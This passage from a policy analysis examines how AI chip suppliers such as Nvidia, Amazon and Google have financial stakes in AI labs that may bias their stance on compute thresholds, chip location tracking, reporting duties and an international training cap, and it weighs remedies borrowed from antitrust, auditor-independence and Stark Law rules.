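Every figure would rise by a third if the chips averaged 30% of top speed instead of 40%, and would fall to a quarter of its value if the chips were four times as fast.

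The November 2026 US rule requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies starting at roughly the 760 chips shown in the table. A cluster of that size would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold. But in about five months it could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 16-chip figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. The paper puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, so only a very well-funded developer could reach California's threshold within a month.

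A regulator could use a supplier's sales records to work out only the maximum amount of training a lab could have done. A lab with 100,000 H100s could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or it could spend the year answering users' queries and train nothing. Only the lab, and perhaps the company running the data centre, would know how the chips were used.

### Are the objections to thresholds sound?

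Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that officials would have to revise thresholds as chips and algorithms improve, and that a change after training might make a model much more capable while using little compute. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, went further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so fixed thresholds will probably fail.

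A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models and also cover ordinary ones. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and would soon fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, a typical training run would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, and the EU's threshold would then cover ordinary models. Many newer models also gain ability by using more compute to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

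These are good reasons to revise thresholds regularly and also test what models can do, but not to have no rule. Hooker may seem to have a conflict of interest because she worked at Cohere, in which Nvidia is an investor, but she proposed alternatives that would still bind labs, including thresholds that move with the field and a broader index of risk. A company that cited the same problems but offered nothing in place of thresholds would be less convincing. Suppliers also have little to gain from the efficiency argument, because it leads to a lower threshold that covers more of their customers.

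Some people propose going beyond thresholds and requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute. Critics warn that this would keep out new companies and that established ones might capture the licensing body. These are serious objections to licences, but much weaker ones to a duty to report.

### What each rule needs from a supplier

| Instrument | Who has the duty | What it needs from a chip supplier | Positions on record |
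|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | The lab | Nothing, though sales records could help check the lab's figures | Google and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice as model developers |
| Reports of large sales or clusters | The buyer or the seller | Delivery records | Huang says the supply chain is too complicated to track |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Clouds, including Google's and Amazon's | Identity checks and usage records | Nvidia supports a law on foreign access |
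| Location checks | The exporter | Chips or software that show where a chip is | Nvidia and AMD's trade association opposed them; Nvidia now requires them of some customers |
| Remote disabling | The exporter | An off-switch built into the chip | Nvidia opposes it |
| International cap on training | Governments, labs and suppliers | Production records and chips that reveal their use | Huang opposes a joint slowdown |

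Thresholds mainly impose duties on labs, so companies that only sell chips have little direct reason to take a position on them. In 2025, Google and Amazon, which train models as well as supplying chips, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how developers can comply with the AI Act, though Google warned that the Act could slow AI in Europe. Nvidia would also have duties if one of its own Nemotron models crossed a threshold. Huang's objections in 2025 and 2026 to separate state laws and to new general AI laws seem to cover SB 53, but in making them he didn't address whether 10^26 is the right number.

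The United States briefly tried compulsory reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. They also had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a month, so officials would have known about the hardware before a lab could finish a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

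The order put the duty on whoever owned the cluster. A duty on the seller would give officials a second set of figures, but sellers don't always know where their chips end up. Huang told senators in December that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That fairly describes a shipment that passes through a server maker and several resellers, but it is a much weaker excuse for a frontier lab's data centre, because Nvidia plans deliveries to such sites years ahead and has guaranteed part of one. A register of these deliveries would also be an attractive target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues warn.

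Cloud companies know more than chip sellers about how much customers use the chips, since they bill by the hour. The same executive order would have made them report foreign customers who rented enough computing for a very large training run. But a customer can split its work between clouds. If a lab divided a run of 10^26 operations equally between three providers, each would see about 3.3 × 10^25, so a regulator would have to combine their reports to see the whole run.

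Nvidia now supports tighter checks on foreign customers. It says it is applying the November rule on remote access and backs legislation to give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Such checks would burden cloud companies more than Nvidia, and they target Chinese developers, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

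### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A company can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow network could still raise a false alarm, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

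Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate, and eight members introduced it in the House, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. Exporters could use timed signals, site inspections or sworn statements. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location checks.

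Nvidia published its best-known objection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that August, although it concerned off-switches more than location. The company said that controls for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared a hardwired off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It pointed to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia did accept optional software that the customer controls.

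This is a strong argument against secret access and remote off-switches. Nvidia's chips run in hospitals and air-traffic systems, and one stolen key could shut down many of them. But location checks need neither. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing (a control that stops a chip working outside a permitted area). Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak out. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* notes that China's cybersecurity regulator had asked whether Nvidia's chips contained back doors. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to want chips that Washington could switch off.

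By December 2025 Nvidia had built software much like what the bill's sponsors wanted. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips and can use communication delays to estimate the chips' location. Installing it is optional, and smugglers presumably would not do so. Google had already been tracking the location of its own AI chips for security, two people told Reuters in 2025.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, still wrote in March 2026 that the bill's mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can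 do this". They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs independent confirmation.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that *neoclouds* (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about the number in one cluster of the size that Biden's order required companies to report. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers that refuse. The announcement suggests that location checks are feasible for known customers, but it does not show whether they would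 work for every exported chip.

Meanwhile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the bill, and by July the Senate planned to add it to its annual defence legislation, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave the last approval needed to put the bill in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence package, as it has done every year for half a century. Opposition from Nvidia's trade association may have helped delay the bill for 18 months, but Congress moves slowly on most bills, and the smuggling scandal gave this one a push it had lacked.

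Even if it becomes law, the Act would do little to oversee American labs, because it concerns exports and would show where a chip is but not whether it is training a model. Officials would have no way to switch off a chip they found in China. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That is much closer to the control Nvidia said it would never build, so Nvidia's new position on location tracking may not help Foster much.

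### An international cap on training

MIRI's draft treaty would require far more from suppliers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approved and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, could operate only at monitored sites. In the example above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could complete a run subject to monitoring, but not a banned one.

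The coalition would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to detect whether a chip was training a model or running an existing one. The plan would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would let labs build more capable models below the limit.

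*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed hardware that would report its computing use to both its custodian and an international agency. Only chip designers could build such hardware well, and they could say it was impossible or take years to build it. Governments could order them to build it, but officials would struggle to judge whether a delay was genuine.

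Scher and colleagues would rely partly on suppliers' goodwill, but also on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and records of electricity use. If each H100 needed 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, 100,000 would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Sixteen would draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than a small workshop uses. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if small clusters become able to run catastrophically dangerous models, governments would have to monitor those too, which may be prohibitively difficult. Electricity records would then help much less, and governments would depend more on records of who bought each chip.

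No government has proposed this treaty, so Huang has not needed to oppose it, but it goes much further than the joint slowdown he rejected in September. If labs stopped all research and development, including training, Nvidia would lose more than $60 billion a year in gross profit on the assumptions used earlier. Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing AI, which MIRI's plan would allow people to keep using. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

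### Reporting on a lab the supplier partly owns

Reporting rules and customer checks would require chip suppliers to inform on their own customers. Owning shares in a lab or guaranteeing its obligations adds to this conflict of interest, because the supplier would lose money if its report harmed the lab.

Suppose a law required Nvidia to report, within a month, every delivery large enough for a 10^26-operation training run, and officials would block a delivery of 100,000 H100s to OpenAI if they knew about it. Nvidia would lose about $2.3 billion in gross profit on the order. If blocking the delivery also cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 5%, Nvidia's 3.5% stake would lose $1.5 billion. If it also raised the chance of default on $105 billion of guarantees by one percentage point, with half the money recoverable, the expected cost would be another $0.5 billion. The lost sale would account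 for a little over half of the $4.4 billion total.

While chips are scarce, however, Nvidia could sell the blocked order to another customer and lose almost nothing, but it would still lose $2 billion on its shares and guarantees. A supplier with no such ties would have little reason to protect one lab when others were waiting for chips, so the stakes matter more here than in Nvidia's general opposition to a slowdown. The 5% and the one percentage point are assumptions, and Nvidia is not known to have withheld information about a lab.

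Google's and Amazon's conflicts of interest are more complicated, because each would be reporting on a lab that it partly owns, rents chips to and competes with. At the November offering price, a 5% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost Amazon about $8 billion and Google about $7 billion, which gives both a reason to protect the lab. But Google might gain if a regulator delayed a rival to Gemini. When Google trains its own models on its own chips, no outside supplier can check what it reports.

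One reply is that suppliers already obey export law, which requires them to screen customers and apply for licences, and they could follow a reporting law in the same way. Large fines would help. If a reporting law copied export law's maximum civil fine of twice the transaction's value, Nvidia could be fined $6.2 billion for hiding a $3.1 billion delivery. On the figures above, while chips were scarce, that fine would deter Nvidia if the chance of discovery was above about a third. Criminal charges or the loss of export licences would deter it at even lower chances of discovery.

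Nvidia's record with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, makes this reply less reassuring. Huang told senators that Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. KIOS reported that Representative Brian Mast, after hearing Nvidia's general counsel, said Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip making company". Investigators have not established that Nvidia broke the law. Nvidia is also not known to have owned any of Megaspeed, so a supplier's checks can fall short even when it has no shares in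 the customer.

Another reply, that suppliers hold small minority stakes, is reasonable for AMD and Broadcom, whose holdings are tiny, and partly reasonable for Nvidia, whose shares give it no control over Anthropic and probably little over OpenAI. It doesn't work for Amazon and Google. Even a supplier with no control over a lab has a reason to keep quiet about it, because its stake loses value whenever the lab does.

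Suppliers may also prefer clear rules to bans on sales. On the eve of Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it had confidence in Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to which countries and in what quantities, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. A year earlier it had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first. By December 2026 Congress was preparing to bar sales of Nvidia's stronger chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has good reason to accept location checks, since they could help it keep selling in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. A cap on training would not help its sales in the same way, because the cap is meant to stop some of the work that labs buy chips to do.

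## What could limit the conflict of interest?

No current or proposed measure would remove a chip supplier's reason to oppose a slowdown. Most deal with shares, but a supplier that sold all its shares in AI labs would still earn money on every chip the labs bought. In the worked example, selling its lab shares would cut Nvidia's loss only from $50 billion to $35 billion, and also giving up its guarantees would cut it to $32 billion. Measures aimed only at shares therefore address the smaller part of the problem for any supplier that earns mainly from sales. Amazon and Google are different because their Anthropic shares are worth far more than what Anthropic pays them in a year.

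The last column of the table applies each measure to the Nvidia example.

| Measure | Who uses or proposes it | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Nvidia's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | US law requires some; regulators are examining Nvidia's | How far others trust the supplier's advice | Every financial tie | $50 billion |
| Non-voting shares | Anthropic | The supplier's power over the lab | The value at risk | $50 billion |
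| Forced sale of lab shares | US courts, in a 1961 case about cars | The loss on shares | Sales and guarantees | $35 billion |
| Ban on shares and guarantees | An inference from US audit rules | The loss on shares and credit | Sales | $32 billion |
| Pause clause in contracts | No known proposer | The lab's cost of pausing | The supplier's wish to sell | $50 billion or more |
| Independent verification | Amodei, MIRI and others | Who reports on the lab | Every financial tie | $50 billion |

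### Forcing a sale

American courts have made a supplier give up a stake in its customer before. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had broken antitrust law by owning 23% of General Motors, because the stake was likely to give du Pont an advantage over other firms selling paint and fabric to the carmaker. Four years later the court ordered du Pont to sell all its shares. Du Pont could still sell paint to General Motors, and presumably wanted to sell as much as before.

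No government appears to have proposed capping chip suppliers' stakes in AI labs, so the effects described here are inferred. A cap of 5% per lab would not affect Nvidia, the largest seller of chips, because its known stakes are all smaller than that. Amazon and Google would have to sell roughly $198 billion of Anthropic shares at the November offering price. A 30% fall in the price would then cost them $33 billion instead of $92 billion.

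Forcing a supplier to sell its stake in a lab has drawbacks too. Until the sale was complete, the supplier would care more than usual about the lab's share price, and during those months it might oppose a pause most strongly. The lab might also have to borrow instead of selling shares, which would leave it less room to slow down.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition law is the obvious tool for ordering a supplier to sell its stake in a lab. Officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined ties between labs and their suppliers, but by December 2026 none had publicly ordered such a sale.

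The fullest account of cloud providers' deals with AI labs is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US antitrust agencies. FTC staff obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend a large part of their investor's money on that investor's cloud services, which they called "circular spending". They did not study Nvidia, and they took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

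Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the FTC report's findings but told readers to skip its section on what the partnerships might lead to, or to read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He now leads the FTC, so the agency is less likely to build on that section. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because the new administration had other priorities.

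The Justice Department has handled antitrust matters involving Nvidia since 2024, when the two agencies divided up the AI industry, according to Fast Company's *Feds to open antitrust inquiries of Microsoft, OpenAI, and Nvidia*. Two people told Reuters in late October 2026 that officials were asking about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials had also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025.

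That last question could matter more for pauses than any inquiry into shares. If Nvidia does ration chips this way and a court stopped it, a lab would have less reason to fear losing its place in the queue after a pause. This is an inference, and the investigation may end without any action. A fine over the Groq deal is more likely than an order to undo it, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had asked for inquiries into such licensing deals, which they called "de facto mergers".

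Routine merger review covers few supplier stakes. Companies must notify the US antitrust agencies before large purchases of voting shares, but buying non-voting shares generally requires no notice. A longer notification form adopted in 2024 required companies that filed to describe any supply relationship between them. A federal court in Texas struck down the form in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), and the agencies returned to the old one while they consider a replacement.

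Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review a minority stake if it gives the investor "material influence" over a company's policy. In September 2024 it dropped its review of Amazon's stake in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small. In November it decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

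The British government has since proposed a closed list of factors that can count as material influence, according to Mondaq's *Q2 2026* (2026). Depending on its contents, the list could exclude a newer kind of influence, such as control over scarce chips. Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026) reports that ministers said after the change of prime minister in July that they had no plans to alter their instructions to the authority.

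EU merger law covers only deals that give an investor lasting control, and the European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not. In 2014 the Commission proposed covering smaller stakes, but it shelved the idea. France's competition authority came closest to addressing chip suppliers' stakes in AI labs in June 2024, when it expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that depend on its chips, such as CoreWeave.

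These authorities ask whether a deal weakens competition, but none has publicly asked whether it makes a lab less willing to pause. Protecting competition can conflict with keeping labs willing to pause. If an authority required Nvidia to treat all labs alike, smaller labs could buy chips more easily, and more of them might join the race to develop AI.

### Votes and inside knowledge

The shares that Anthropic's suppliers hold carry no vote in choosing directors. This gives the suppliers less power to act on their financial interest but doesn't change that interest, because non-voting shares lose as much value as voting shares when a lab slows down.

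A supplier can also make its views known to a lab without having a vote. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. An investor with advance notice could learn of a planned pause and argue against it before the public knew. The staff's summary of the study quotes one investor describing the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

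Regulators' attention seems to have had some effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the partnership. A stricter measure would be a firewall, which would bar the staff who manage an investor's stake from sharing what they learn with those who sell chips or build rival models. FTC staff asked how the cloud companies pass information between these teams, but did not propose a ban. A firewall could protect a lab's trade secrets, but it could not hide a long pause in AI development, because the people selling chips have to know a year or two ahead how many the lab will want.

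### Disclosure

If legislators know what a supplier stands to lose from an AI slowdown, they can give its advice less weight. Nvidia's investors want much the same information. Critics say Nvidia's guarantees and customer financing hide its true exposure, according to Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia*. Nvidia said in November that it would file its quarterly report late while a board committee completed a review.

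The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, is examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, had said a month earlier that the agency was checking whether AI companies fully disclosed their risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is investigating whether Nvidia misled investors about chips reaching China. None of these inquiries has established wrongdoing.

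Lobbying reports are less informative because a company must list the bills it lobbied on and its total spending for the quarter, but need not say whether it supported or opposed each bill. A better report would list the supplier's lab shares, guarantees and loans next to each bill that affects them. This proposal is an inference from the gap in the current rules.

Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Legislators have more time and other sources of advice, so the effect on them might be smaller.

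### Why auditors may not own shares in their clients

US rules for auditors go beyond disclosure. An accounting firm may not own any shares, bonds or options in a company it audits, however small the holding. The ban also covers the people who work on the audit, their supervisors, other partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all of them. The rules are meant to make auditors independent "both in fact and in appearance", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021).

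Auditor independence rules also bar most loans between an audit firm and its client. SEC staff warn in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* that if a client owes large fees for a long time, the auditor may appear to have a direct interest in how well the client does. By the same logic, Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI would be as much of a problem as its shares in the company. No regulator has applied these rules to a chip supplier, so this too is an inference.

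The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients does not remove the conflict created by their fees. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from a Texas accountants' body, notes that companies still pay and supervise their auditors, and that this has often hurt investors. Congress added more protections in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Independent directors now hire the auditor, the lead partner must step down after five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms.

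Chip suppliers differ from auditors in two ways. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on what it finds, while a supplier's income rises with the amount of computing a lab does, which a slowdown might limit. An auditor's job is also to tell the public the truth about its client, but a supplier has no such duty unless a law creates one, such as a requirement to report large deliveries. Auditor independence rules would fit the people who inspect labs much better than the companies that sell to them.

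### Why doctors may not refer patients to their own businesses

The Stark Law bars doctors from referring patients for certain services to a business with which they or their close family have a financial relationship, if Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would pay. It took effect in 1992 for laboratory tests, and Congress later extended it to scans, physical therapy and other services. If a doctor breaks this rule, Medicare refuses the bill, and the government does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

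A 1989 report from the health department's inspector general supported the law. It found that Medicare patients whose doctors owned or invested in laboratories received 45% more laboratory services than Medicare patients in general. Those patients may have been sicker, so a later study that compared the same doctors over time is more convincing. In 2012 Congress's Government Accountability Office found that doctors who began referring patients to their own scanners ordered about 67% more MRI and CT scans in 2010 than in 2008. Such referrals were legal under an exception for services provided within a doctor's own practice. Ownership can therefore change professional judgement, at least when the owner profits directly from each decision.

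Under the Stark Law, a doctor may own a laboratory as long as she refers no Medicare patients to it. Applying the same principle to chip suppliers is again an inference, but it would let Google keep its Anthropic shares while forbidding it to certify that Anthropic had complied with a pause, or to favour Anthropic when chips were scarce.

Patients depend on a doctor's advice, whereas AI labs know more than Nvidia does about how much training they need. Medicare can enforce the law by withholding payment, but that would rarely work for AI chips because private companies pay for almost all of them. The law exempts shares in large listed companies, partly because one doctor's referrals hardly affect their value. Nvidia's decisions could greatly affect OpenAI's value, so a rule for suppliers should not copy that exemption.

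Most importantly, the Stark Law does not stop a surgeon from recommending an operation and then performing it for a fee. Similarly, a rule that only required chip suppliers to give up their shares in AI labs would not cover their chip sales.

### A pause clause in the contract

A pause clause would suspend part of a lab's take-or-pay payments while the lab dealt with a safety problem. No published contract between a lab and a supplier appears to contain one. In 2025, FTC staff asked about possible alternatives to committed cloud spending but did not suggest a pause clause, so this design is an inference.

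Many commercial contracts excuse a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, such as a government order. Those clauses often leave the duty to pay in place, and they would rarely cover a pause that the lab chose. A clause covering such a pause would have to specify what triggers it. If the lab alone could decide, it might cite safety whenever business was bad, so an outside evaluator or a regulator should have to confirm the reason.

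Suppose a lab pays $100 billion a year and the clause lets it suspend 30% of that for six months. The seller would receive $15 billion less that year. If the lab paid that amount at the end of the contract, five years later, the delay would cost the seller about $5.7 billion at a 10% annual discount rate. Renting out half of the idle capacity during the suspension would bring in $7.5 billion, which would more than cover the loss, leaving aside the cost of supplying the postponed capacity later. But if every lab paused at once, the seller might find no other customers.

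The clause would make it easier for the lab to pause, but the seller would bear part of the cost and have more reason to object. Lenders who rely on the lab's payments would probably want a higher interest rate or a stronger guarantee. Labs would also have to negotiate the clause before signing, since later changes may need other parties' consent. For example, changes to OpenAI's Ohio lease need Nvidia's consent.

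### Who does the checking

Another approach is to accept that suppliers want to sell chips and stop relying on them for information about labs. Amodei's evaluators, the White House accord's external auditors or the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty could provide that information instead. An evaluator who found that a lab had broken a limit on training would lose no chip sales by reporting it. Suppliers would still have to provide sales records, but a regulator could compare those records with the inspectors' findings.

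Evaluators can have conflicts of interest as well. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to put $250 million into British AI safety research. Nvidia takes in that much in about five hours, but it could be a large part of a research group's budget. A group that hoped for another grant might hesitate to recommend a rule that would cut chip sales, although funding research is not the same as paying an inspector. If the auditor rules applied to evaluators, they could not own shares in labs or chip suppliers, or depend on either for loans.

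Evaluators would still need funding. The public board that inspects US audit firms gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which cannot choose their inspector or withhold the money if they dislike a finding. A similar levy could fund inspections of labs, though no government appears to have proposed one. A levy of 0.1% on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $430 million a year. Evaluators would also need a legal right of entry, because the labs had not yet given them the full access promised in September.
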